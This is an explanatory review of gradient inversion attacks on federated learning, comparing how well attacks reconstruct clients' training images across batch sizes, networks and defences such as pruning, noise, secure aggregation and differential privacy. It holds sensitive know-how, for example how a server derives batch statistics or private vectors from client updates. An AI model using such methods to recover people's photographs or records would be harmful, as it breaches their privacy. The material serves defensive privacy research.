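| Version of the attack | Gradient distance at the end | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 8.625 | 9.96 dB | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching alone | 4.190 | 10.75 dB | 0.919 |
| With priors and batch statistics | 3.206 | 12.06 dB | 0.655 |
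| With eight runs and an aligned average | 2.685 | 12.93 dB | 0.484 |

The second column is strong evidence that the search was failing. If gradient matching alone had reached a true minimum, adding a penalty could only have made the match worse or left it unchanged. Instead, the match improved from 4.190 to 3.206, so gradient matching alone had stopped well short of the best match available. Even the full attack ended with the wrong images, at almost a third of the starting distance, while the client's images would give a distance of about zero.

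This doesn't prove that only one batch fits the gradient. A better search might reduce the gradient mismatch to zero and still produce the wrong photographs. But on this network, the attack hadn't reduced the mismatch enough for that to matter.

### What the batch statistics add

GradInversion's priors include total variation and a penalty on large pixel values, but the most powerful comes from batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel of a network's activations using its mean and variance over the batch. If the attacker knows those means and variances, they can penalise dummy images that produce different ones. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 such channels, so their means and variances give the attacker 53,120 numbers in addition to the gradient.

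In their main results, Yin and colleagues assumed that the client sends the exact statistics of its batch along with the gradient. They also tried the averages stored in the network, which describe the training data in general. The exact statistics gave 12.93 dB and an LPIPS of 0.484, compared with 11.24 dB and 0.633 for the stored averages. Du and colleagues consider access to the exact statistics a strong assumption, because clients don't usually have to upload them.

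Valadi and colleagues found that the server can sometimes compute the batch's statistics. Many clients return the network's running averages, which each training step updates by mixing 90% of the old value with 10% of the new batch's value. The server knows the old value because it sent it. If a channel's running mean was 0.50 when the server sent the model and 0.53 when it came back, the client's batch had a mean of 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The calculation is exact only if the client took a single local step.

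Batch normalisation also adds to the attacker's computation. When a client trains with it in the usual mode, each image's activations depend on the rest of the batch. Changing one dummy image then changes the gradients of all the others, so the attacker can't store and reuse those gradients as DLG's rotation would otherwise allow.

Priors also make the scores harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues included DeepInversion, a method that generates typical images of a class from the trained network without using the client's gradient. It scored 10.13 dB, slightly worse than DLG, but its LPIPS of 0.728 was far better than DLG's and slightly better than the 0.749 of the attack by Geiping and colleagues. So a realistic picture of the right class can score well on LPIPS without revealing anything about the client's photograph beyond its label.

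### Batches of 48 and 100

Geiping and colleagues tested their attack on a batch of 100 CIFAR-100 images and a wide 32-layer ResNet. Most of the reconstructed images were unrecognisable, but they show five in which the object is still visible. They had expected all the images to be about equally distorted. They describe the success of individual images as "semi-random, depending on the initialization", which fits a search that gets stuck in different places on different runs.

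Five pictures from one batch are too few to estimate a recovery rate, and Geiping and colleagues chose them by eye. The pictures still show that averaging 100 gradients does not make every image safe. An attacker who repeated the run with fresh noise might well recover a different five.

Yin and colleagues used a stricter test on batches of up to 48 ImageNet photographs. For each reconstruction, they found the most similar image in the original dataset and checked whether it was the client's. At a batch size of 48, they found the client's image for about 28% of the 240 images they tested. Picking at random among the 50 validation images of the right class would succeed only 2% of the time, so the reconstructions clearly contain details of particular photographs. But a reconstruction can match the right photograph without being a good copy of it. To identify photographs this way, an attacker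 would also need a collection that already contains them, and few private photographs are in such a collection.

The size of an image's gradient helps explain why some images are much more exposed than others. An image that the network handles badly has a large gradient and makes up more of the batch's average gradient. When Yin and colleagues built batches from the image with the largest gradient in each ImageNet class, the share of images they could identify at a batch size of 48 nearly doubled. In an ordinary client's batch, the unusual photographs are therefore at greatest risk, and the average reconstruction quality understates that risk.

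### Searching inside a generator

Other attacks reduce the number of unknowns by searching for the inputs to an image generator instead of for pixels. If a generator takes 128 numbers per image, eight photographs involve 1,024 unknowns instead of 1.2 million. Every guess looks like a photograph, so the search can't end in noise. But the number of unknowns still grows in proportion to the batch, and performance still degrades quickly, as *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) points out.

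*GIFD* (2023) compares five attacks on ImageNet at batch sizes up to 32, with no repeated labels. Two of them, GradInversion and the cosine attack by Geiping and colleagues, search over pixels. The other three use a generator. GGL, the method from *Auditing Privacy Defenses*, adjusts only the generator's input. GIAS also adjusts the generator itself, and GIFD searches over the generator's internal features. The table gives mean PSNR in decibels.

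| Batch size | Cosine attack | GradInversion | GGL | GIAS | GIFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.46 | 17.44 | 12.75 | 17.14 | 20.62 |
| 2 | 15.24 | 14.73 | 12.89 | 16.17 | 16.75 |
| 4 | 14.37 | 14.09 | 13.19 | 15.59 | 16.43 |
| 8 | 13.66 | 13.30 | 12.60 | 15.21 | 15.49 |
| 16 | 13.15 | 12.78 | 11.80 | 14.45 | 14.65 |
| 32 | 12.08 | 11.88 | 11.09 | 13.61 | 13.81 |

For most of the attacks, the scores in the table fall most steeply between one image and two, then decline gradually, with no sudden failure at eight. Because the labels were all different, the order of the images was fixed, yet quality still dropped as the batch grew.

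GIFD gains about 3 dB over the cosine attack on a single image but only 1.5 to 2 dB on larger batches. GGL loses less than 2 dB over the whole range of batch sizes because its score is already poor on the smallest. Guo and colleagues explain that an attack like GGL, which adjusts only the input of a fixed generator, can produce similar-looking images but not the originals.

Du and colleagues found that a generator-based attack gave a small benefit at batch sizes where the pixel search had failed completely. At 50 images, it recovered 0.27% of images, and it recovered the most exposed image in 7.5% of cases. At batch sizes of five and ten, though, the pixel search recovered more. A generator helps the search avoid nonsense images, but it also limits the results to images the generator can produce.

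### What newer attacks and evaluations find

Du and colleagues conclude from their tests that attacks perform well when the resolution is below 64×64 and the batch size is below 30. The batch size limit comes from CIFAR-100 and seems high compared with their stricter count on CIFAR-10, where only 4% of images passed at a batch size of 20. The gap is another sign that the number of classes matters a lot.

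*FEDLAD* (2024) ran DLG and several later attacks in one framework on batches of up to 32 CIFAR-10 images. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, generally fell as the batch grew. GradInversion was an exception. It did better at eight images, then dropped to about the level of DLG and the cosine attack. *FEDLAD* attributes the drop partly to GradInversion's label recovery, which works best when no label repeats.

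Attacks from 2026 have improved the search, but reconstruction still gets worse as the batch grows. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) uses as its prior a generative model trained to turn noise into images. Its attack had a lower squared error than earlier attacks at every batch size tested, but its structural similarity on Tiny ImageNet was still only 0.444. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which attacks vision transformers that clients fine-tune, shows its example reconstructions at batch sizes of 4 and 16.

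Another approach takes more constraints from the gradient itself. The rows of a fully connected layer's gradient are weighted sums of the images' inputs to that layer, so an attacker can use them to find the space that contains all those inputs. With eight images and a layer of 768 inputs, this can reduce the unknowns at that layer from 768 to eight per image. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* adds this condition to the search and reports substantial improvements in certain settings. It also finds that assuming a somewhat larger batch than the client used generally doesn't worsen the results, so an attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size.

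These gains suggest that the search, not the gradient, is the bottleneck at such batch sizes. The subspace condition uses only information that the attacker already had. Yin and colleagues also added no information when they went from one run to eight runs with a shared average, yet the images came closer to the client's and the match improved. SPEAR recovered batches of 50 images exactly from the same gradients that had given gradient matching only rough copies. Two of the 2019 explanations still hold: the search sends one mixed error signal to many images, and it gets stuck among their false minima. Repeated labels and training make both problems worse by making the images' gradients more alike. The number of orderings and the memory that L-BFGS needs explain very little of the failure.

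The network can also be a bigger obstacle than the batch size. Guo and colleagues found that the cosine attack did worse on a single image with a ResNet-50 than on a batch of 64 with a ResNet-18. They attribute this to deeper networks having more local minima, the same difficulty that a larger batch creates.

Valadi and colleagues developed a test to distinguish a failed search from missing information. They move in a straight line from random noise to the client's image. At each point they check whether a step towards the image reduces the gradient distance more than any of ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often wins, an attacker who starts from noise has nothing to guide them.

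Valadi and colleagues applied this to single CIFAR-10 images and several modern networks. On MaxViT-T, a random step won 76% of the time, and the attack failed. On Swin-T it never won, and the attack succeeded from any starting point. On ConvNeXt-T, a random step won only 1% of the time, yet the full attack still failed unless it started close to the client's image. The researchers think the gradients of such networks contain too little information, but say their results don't establish this. False minima away from the straight line could produce the same pattern. Either way, the attack fails on these networks even when the client hasn't averaged gradients over several images.

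## What the results say about federated learning in practice

In DLG's tests, the client computed one gradient from a few small images, using a model with random weights, and sent it unaltered. Clients in deployed systems usually take many local training steps, starting from weights trained in earlier rounds, and they may mask or alter their updates before sending them. Each of these differences can weaken an attack, but published results differ on how much.

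### Local steps

Geiping and colleagues let a client take 100 local steps on one image and found reconstruction quality "unimpeded". Du and colleagues attacked small batches, and the images became unrecognisable after two to four updates. They set the limit for recognisability at an LPIPS of 0.1.

| Local updates | LPIPS, four CIFAR-10 images | LPIPS, eight CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
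| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Geiping and colleagues used 0.0001, so 100 steps moved the weights about as far as a single step at 0.01, and the 100 gradients were nearly identical. In the one-pixel model, with an input of 0.5, the hundredth gradient would be 0.3% smaller than the first at a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 80% smaller at 0.1. Geiping and colleagues' attack did fail at 0.1, though they point out that training would diverge at that rate anyway. Du and colleagues give no learning rate for the tests in the table, but they used 0.01 in their experiment on training stages.

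The number of images matters too. A client with one image computes every gradient from that image. In the one-pixel model, the weight gradient is always the input, 0.5, times the bias gradient, so dividing the total change in the weight by the total change in the bias gives the exact input after any number of steps. With several images, each image's share of the gradient changes as the weights change.

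The two groups' attackers also use the update differently. In Geiping and colleagues' test, the attacker takes as many steps on the dummy image as the client took on the real one, then compares the total weight changes. In the tests in the table, the attacker treats the whole change as a single gradient. Du and colleagues derive a formula in which the reconstruction error grows with each extra update, because the later gradients are added to the one the attacker wants. But the formula counts those gradients as error even when they are near copies of the first and only increase the sum's length, and cosine distance ignores length.

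In a further test by Du and colleagues, the client used a new mini-batch of four CIFAR-10 images for each step, and copying the client's steps made little difference to the attack. After ten steps, LPIPS was 0.143 for an attacker who knew the client's settings and 0.145 for one who didn't. Much of the failure may come from the number of images, because ten mini-batches contain 40 images and a single gradient of 50 images already gave an LPIPS of 0.117 elsewhere in their paper. Geiping and colleagues' results also suggest that repeating a batch harms the attack less than splitting it. With eight images in one batch, they measured 16.49 dB after one step and 16.58 dB after five. With eight images split into four mini-batches of two, the score fell to 14.66 dB.

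None of these tests is close to the case of a FedAvg client that takes 240 steps on 600 images. The evidence suggests that such a client's images would be very hard to reconstruct, but a test of 100 tiny steps on one image provides little information about that case.

### Early and late rounds

Du and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with five clients for 100 rounds, and ran the cosine attack in every round. The attack worked only in the early rounds. On VGG-11, for example, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about round 15, which is worse than a plain image of the average colour would score.

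To explain the decline, they measured how smoothly the gradient responds to changes in the image. Their score, IGSA, is the reciprocal of the average rate at which the gradient changes over 10,000 slightly altered copies of the client's image, each within a distance of 0.001 of the original. A high score means a small change in the image makes a small change in the gradient. Scores were high in the rounds when the attack worked, and low and erratic later.

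The correlation is useful, but smoothness alone doesn't make an image recoverable. In the one-pixel model, an input of 10 would score hundreds of times higher than an input of 0.5, yet it is harder to recover because the gradient there hardly changes with the input. Valadi and colleagues add that IGSA describes only the area around the client's image, while a search starts from noise and has to reach that area.

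Attacks can also work on trained networks, not only early in training. Geiping and colleagues' attack averaged 20.12 dB on a trained ResNet-18 and recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152. They used validation images, which the network had not been trained on. Images that a client has trained on many times probably produce smaller gradients, which would make them harder to recover than the images in this test.

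The attack's results on the ResNet-152 varied widely. It recovered two photographs of tench clearly, but almost nothing of one of a black swan. A capercaillie's feathers turned bluer, as is typical of its class, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice in their reconstructions. Du and colleagues found that reconstructions of clocks showed the outline but not the time, and that numbers and text disappeared. An attack on a trained network may therefore recover the kind of object in a photograph but not the details that make the photograph private.

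The difficulty of reconstructing images from late-round updates doesn't protect a client that also took part in early rounds. The server can keep the client's first update, and the client usually trains on the same photographs throughout.

### Which networks leak

Small design choices can affect the attack as much as training does. Du and colleagues removed the shortcuts in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 one at a time, and every removal made the attack less effective, especially near the input. They argue that shortcuts give the gradient more paths back to the early layers, so it contains more information about the image.

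Their test on GoogLeNet, a network built from blocks with filters of several sizes, suggests that the search also limits reconstruction quality. Matching the gradient of all the network's weights gave an LPIPS of 0.205. Matching only the gradient of the first block, which has 2.27% of the weights, improved this to 0.088. Discarding entries can't add information, so the full gradient must have contained enough for the better result.

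Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width. One applies batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution, the other after it. In attacks on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, only the first version leaked recognisable content. The second became vulnerable when the client normalised with fixed, stored averages instead of its batch's own statistics. Valadi and colleagues suggest that using the batch's own statistics makes the gradient depend on the images in a more complicated way, which hinders the search for them.

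They also attacked five modern ImageNet classifiers at full resolution, one image at a time and with the label known. Only Swin-T, a vision transformer, gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost to noise. The attack failed on three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) even with a single image when clients trained them normally. On the detectors, a random step did better than a step towards the client's image in 88% to 97% of comparisons, so the search had almost nothing to guide it towards that image.

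These are strong negative results for the attacks tested, because the conditions otherwise favoured the attacker. But each setting had only one target image, and the ImageNet target was chosen because Swin-T leaked it, which may make the other networks look safer than they are. Valadi and colleagues also exclude attacks that use a learned image prior, such as GradViT, which reconstructed 224×224 photographs from a vision transformer's gradients with the help of a pretrained convolutional network. They also warn that common medical-imaging networks, which are small and take low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

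### Fine-tuned vision transformers

Many clients now fine-tune a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. One method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The client then shares far fewer gradient entries, which should make reconstruction harder.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise*, from November 2026, tests this on ViT-Small, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and adds a vector, called a positional embedding, to each patch to mark its position. If these embeddings are frozen, the client sends no gradient for them, and an attacker may put the right patches in the wrong places. In this attack, the server restores the missing position information by adding trainable positional embeddings to every layer. It then uses an image generator to search for the training images.

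| Images | Batch size | Mean PSNR, ordinary LoRA | Mean PSNR, added embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15.77 dB | 25.91 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 12.10 dB | 20.97 dB |
| Faces (CelebA) | 1 | 11.71 dB | 19.54 dB |
| Cars | 1 | 9.04 dB | 20.78 dB |

With 16 images and two to eight local steps, the modified attack scored 13.1 to 13.6 dB, little better than a plain image of the average colour. Most of the gain therefore disappears in the setting closest to FedAvg.

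*Breaking the Privacy Promise* calls its server honest but curious because the server discloses the embeddings and does not change the clients' training procedure. The server does not meet Geiping and colleagues' definition of the term, because it changes the architecture in a way that suits the attack. The results still matter to clients, who would have little reason to refuse a model with extra embeddings, particularly as the paper reports that the embeddings improve performance.

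### Noise, rounding and pruning

Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of altering the gradient before sending it, and measured the accuracy of the resulting model on CIFAR-100.

| Change to the gradient | Model accuracy | Stops DLG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | no |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻⁴ | 75.6% | no |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻³ | 73.3% | no |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻² | 45.3% | yes |
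| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻¹ | 1% or less | yes |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 76.1% | no |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | yes |

Laplace noise gave almost the same results as Gaussian noise. Half precision fails as a defence because it keeps about three significant digits of each gradient entry, which is more than enough for the search to reconstruct the images.

Zhu and colleagues also tried pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. Pruning up to 10% had almost no effect, 20% left visible flaws in the reconstruction, and higher rates made it unrecognisable. They report no accuracy figures for pruning, but cite earlier work in which clients compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy. They recommend pruning as the most effective defence that leaves the training settings unchanged. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that defences prevent leakage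 only when they start to reduce accuracy.

### Attacks adapted to the defences

DLG treats the zeros in a pruned gradient as real values to match. An attacker who recognises the zeros can ignore them and match the remaining entries. In the small network in DLG's code, 90% pruning leaves about 9,300 entries, which is still three times the number of pixel values in one image.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compares attacks of different strengths on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations. CI-Net is a generative attack that can handle large batches. The last two columns show structural similarity.

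| Defence | Model accuracy | iDLG | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.397 | 0.987 |
| 90% pruning | 89.66% | 0.022 | 0.851 |
| Noise, scale 0.001 | 87.09% | 0.349 | 0.944 |
| Noise, scale 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.145 | 0.293 |

Pruning protects well against iDLG and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, but CI-Net still recovers most of the image. Pruning worked better against CI-Net on chest X-rays and ImageNet, where the attack scored 0.360 and 0.109. The sigmoid network also makes the attacker's job easier, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical deployment.

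Du and colleagues are more optimistic about simple defences. In their tests, rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%. The 8-bit rounding in the 2019 tests lowered accuracy much more, probably because Du and colleagues' method rounds up or down at random, so the errors average out over many updates.

However, their standard for an acceptable defence is loose, because it allows an accuracy loss of up to 30%. They also ran ROG, an attack designed for altered gradients. Against pruned gradients from a Swin transformer on CIFAR-100, it reached an LPIPS of 0.091, which counts as a privacy leak by their own limit. Clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, protected the images less, with an LPIPS of 0.045 on the same network and data.

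Tests on LoRA confirm that clipping is a poor defence by itself. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, clipping the gradient's length lowered structural similarity only from 0.79 to 0.77, as expected, because shortening a gradient doesn't change its direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the similarity to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 lowered it to 0.03.

### What secure aggregation guarantees

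In secure aggregation, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel when the server adds up the updates. Suppose one client's update is 5 and another's is 3, and they agree on the number 40. The first sends 45 and the second sends −37. The server adds these to get the correct sum, 8, but neither number alone reveals anything about a client's update.

Secure aggregation can be used with convolutional networks even though it needs integer gradients. A client can multiply each entry by a million, round it and send the integer, and the server can divide the sum by a million afterwards. Zhu and colleagues considered cryptography the most secure defence, but objected in 2019 that the integer requirement makes secure aggregation incompatible with most convolutional networks. Google's production system already offered secure aggregation as an option that year, and Ren and Zhang now describe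 it as "a practical middle ground" between full encryption and no protection.

The overhead is a more reasonable objection. Du and colleagues write that it grows exponentially with the number of clients. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of clients, but 100 clients still form 4,950 pairs. Zhu and colleagues' other objection, that homomorphic encryption protects only against the server, still applies. The server adds up updates that it cannot read, but the participants still see the combined result.

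Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from the sum, which is like the gradient of one large batch. If 100 clients each compute a gradient on ten images, the attacker has to separate 1,000 images, far more than the passive attacks discussed here have recovered. The protection is much weaker with few clients. If only two hospitals take part, either one can subtract its own update from the sum and obtain the other's exactly. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* reports high-fidelity reconstructions even under secure aggregation, but its advantage shrinks at batch sizes of 16 and 32, so such reconstructions probably require a sum over few images.

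### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single image can affect what the server sees. A method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one image and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S with the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S with the second) + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To provide this guarantee, a client typically clips each image's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise in proportion to that maximum. Adding noise without clipping, as in the 2019 tests, does not provide the guarantee, because nothing limits how much an unusual image can affect the shared gradient.

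Suppose an attacker knows everything about a dataset except one image, which is equally likely to be any of a million candidates. Under differential privacy with ε = 4, and ignoring δ, the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate can rise from one in a million to at most about 55 in a million (e^4 ≈ 55), whatever search method or computing power they use. This limit applies to one use of the data, so a client that takes part in many rounds must spread its ε over all of them.

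The guarantee of differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three differentially private methods with ε = 4 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Ordinary FedAvg reached 70.0% accuracy, while the private methods reached 29.1%, 50.9% and 52.2%.

Some of this noise was needed only because the clients didn't trust the server, so each had to add enough to protect its own update. If 100 clients each add noise of a given size, the noise in the sum is ten times as large as if a trusted party had added it once. Secure aggregation can remove this extra noise. Since the server sees only the sum, each client can add a tenth as much, and the total is still enough to protect each update.

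### New defences from November 2026

Ren and Zhang propose NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, in proportion to its length. In one setting, the cosine similarity between the true and altered gradients is always 0.2, which makes the noise 4.9 times as long as the gradient. NODE's noise shrinks with the gradients late in training, while ordinary noise stays the same size and becomes much larger than they are. On CIFAR-10, the model kept 90.30% accuracy while the structural similarity between CI-Net's reconstructions and the training images fell from 0.987 to 0.242. A stronger setting, which Ren and Zhang recommend for sensitive data, lowered it to 0.079.

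Ren and Zhang also state that, under an assumption about the size of individual gradients, NODE gives the same differential privacy as ordinary noise. This can't be true of the algorithm they describe. If a client trained on one image, a server with a candidate image can compute its gradient and check whether the altered gradient has exactly the right angle and length relative to it. Practically no image except the client's will pass this check. NODE may therefore stop a search that starts from random noise but still let a server confirm that the client trained on a photograph the server already has.

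In Guo and colleagues' HyperFL++, each client sends only the parameters of its hypernetwork, a second network that produces the weights of the layers that extract features from images. The client keeps its classifier and the hypernetwork's input, a vector of 128 numbers, private. HyperFL++ was more accurate than FedAvg in most tests, partly because each client had a model fitted to its own data. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Geiping and colleagues scored 16.16 dB against FedAvg and 8.31 dB against HyperFL++.

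That attack dates from 2020 and wasn't designed for hypernetworks. Guo and colleagues argue that reconstruction is infeasible without the private vector and the classifier. But the hypernetwork is fully connected, so if its first layer has ordinary weights and biases, a server that receives a single-step update can compute the private vector by division. The server would still lack the classifier, so this doesn't break the defence, but the private vector would no longer be secret.

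### How serious is the risk?

Geiping and colleagues conclude that only provable differential privacy can guarantee security, but that companies have an economic reason to do without it, because both differential privacy and secure aggregation can be costly. Du and colleagues call the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", and Valadi and colleagues consider reconstruction improbable for modern image networks when the attacker has no learned prior. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a defence without a guarantee can still stop every attack tried so far.

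The closed-form attacks more directly challenge the view that the risk has been overstated. SPEAR had already recovered batches of 20 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly when Du and colleagues wrote that analytical methods let an honest-but-curious server reconstruct only a single image, and only on shallow models. In 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered most images in batches of 128 without altering the model. Valadi and colleagues leave out such attacks on the grounds that they typically require a malicious server, but neither SPEAR nor the 2026 attack requires one.

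Both attacks need a fully connected layer at the front of the network, so they don't overturn the results for modern image classifiers. They matter more for tables of patient records, where such a layer is a natural choice. The Swedish project that ended over privacy concerns used tables and had only two participants. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not transfer to tabular data. They also report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided each project assesses its specific risks.

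For photographs, the practical risk depends heavily on the deployment. A phone that takes many local steps and sends its update through secure aggregation with hundreds of others gives the attacks described here very little usable information. The risk is greater for a clinic that sends a small network's unprotected gradients, computed on a few scans, because this setup is much closer to DLG's original experiment.
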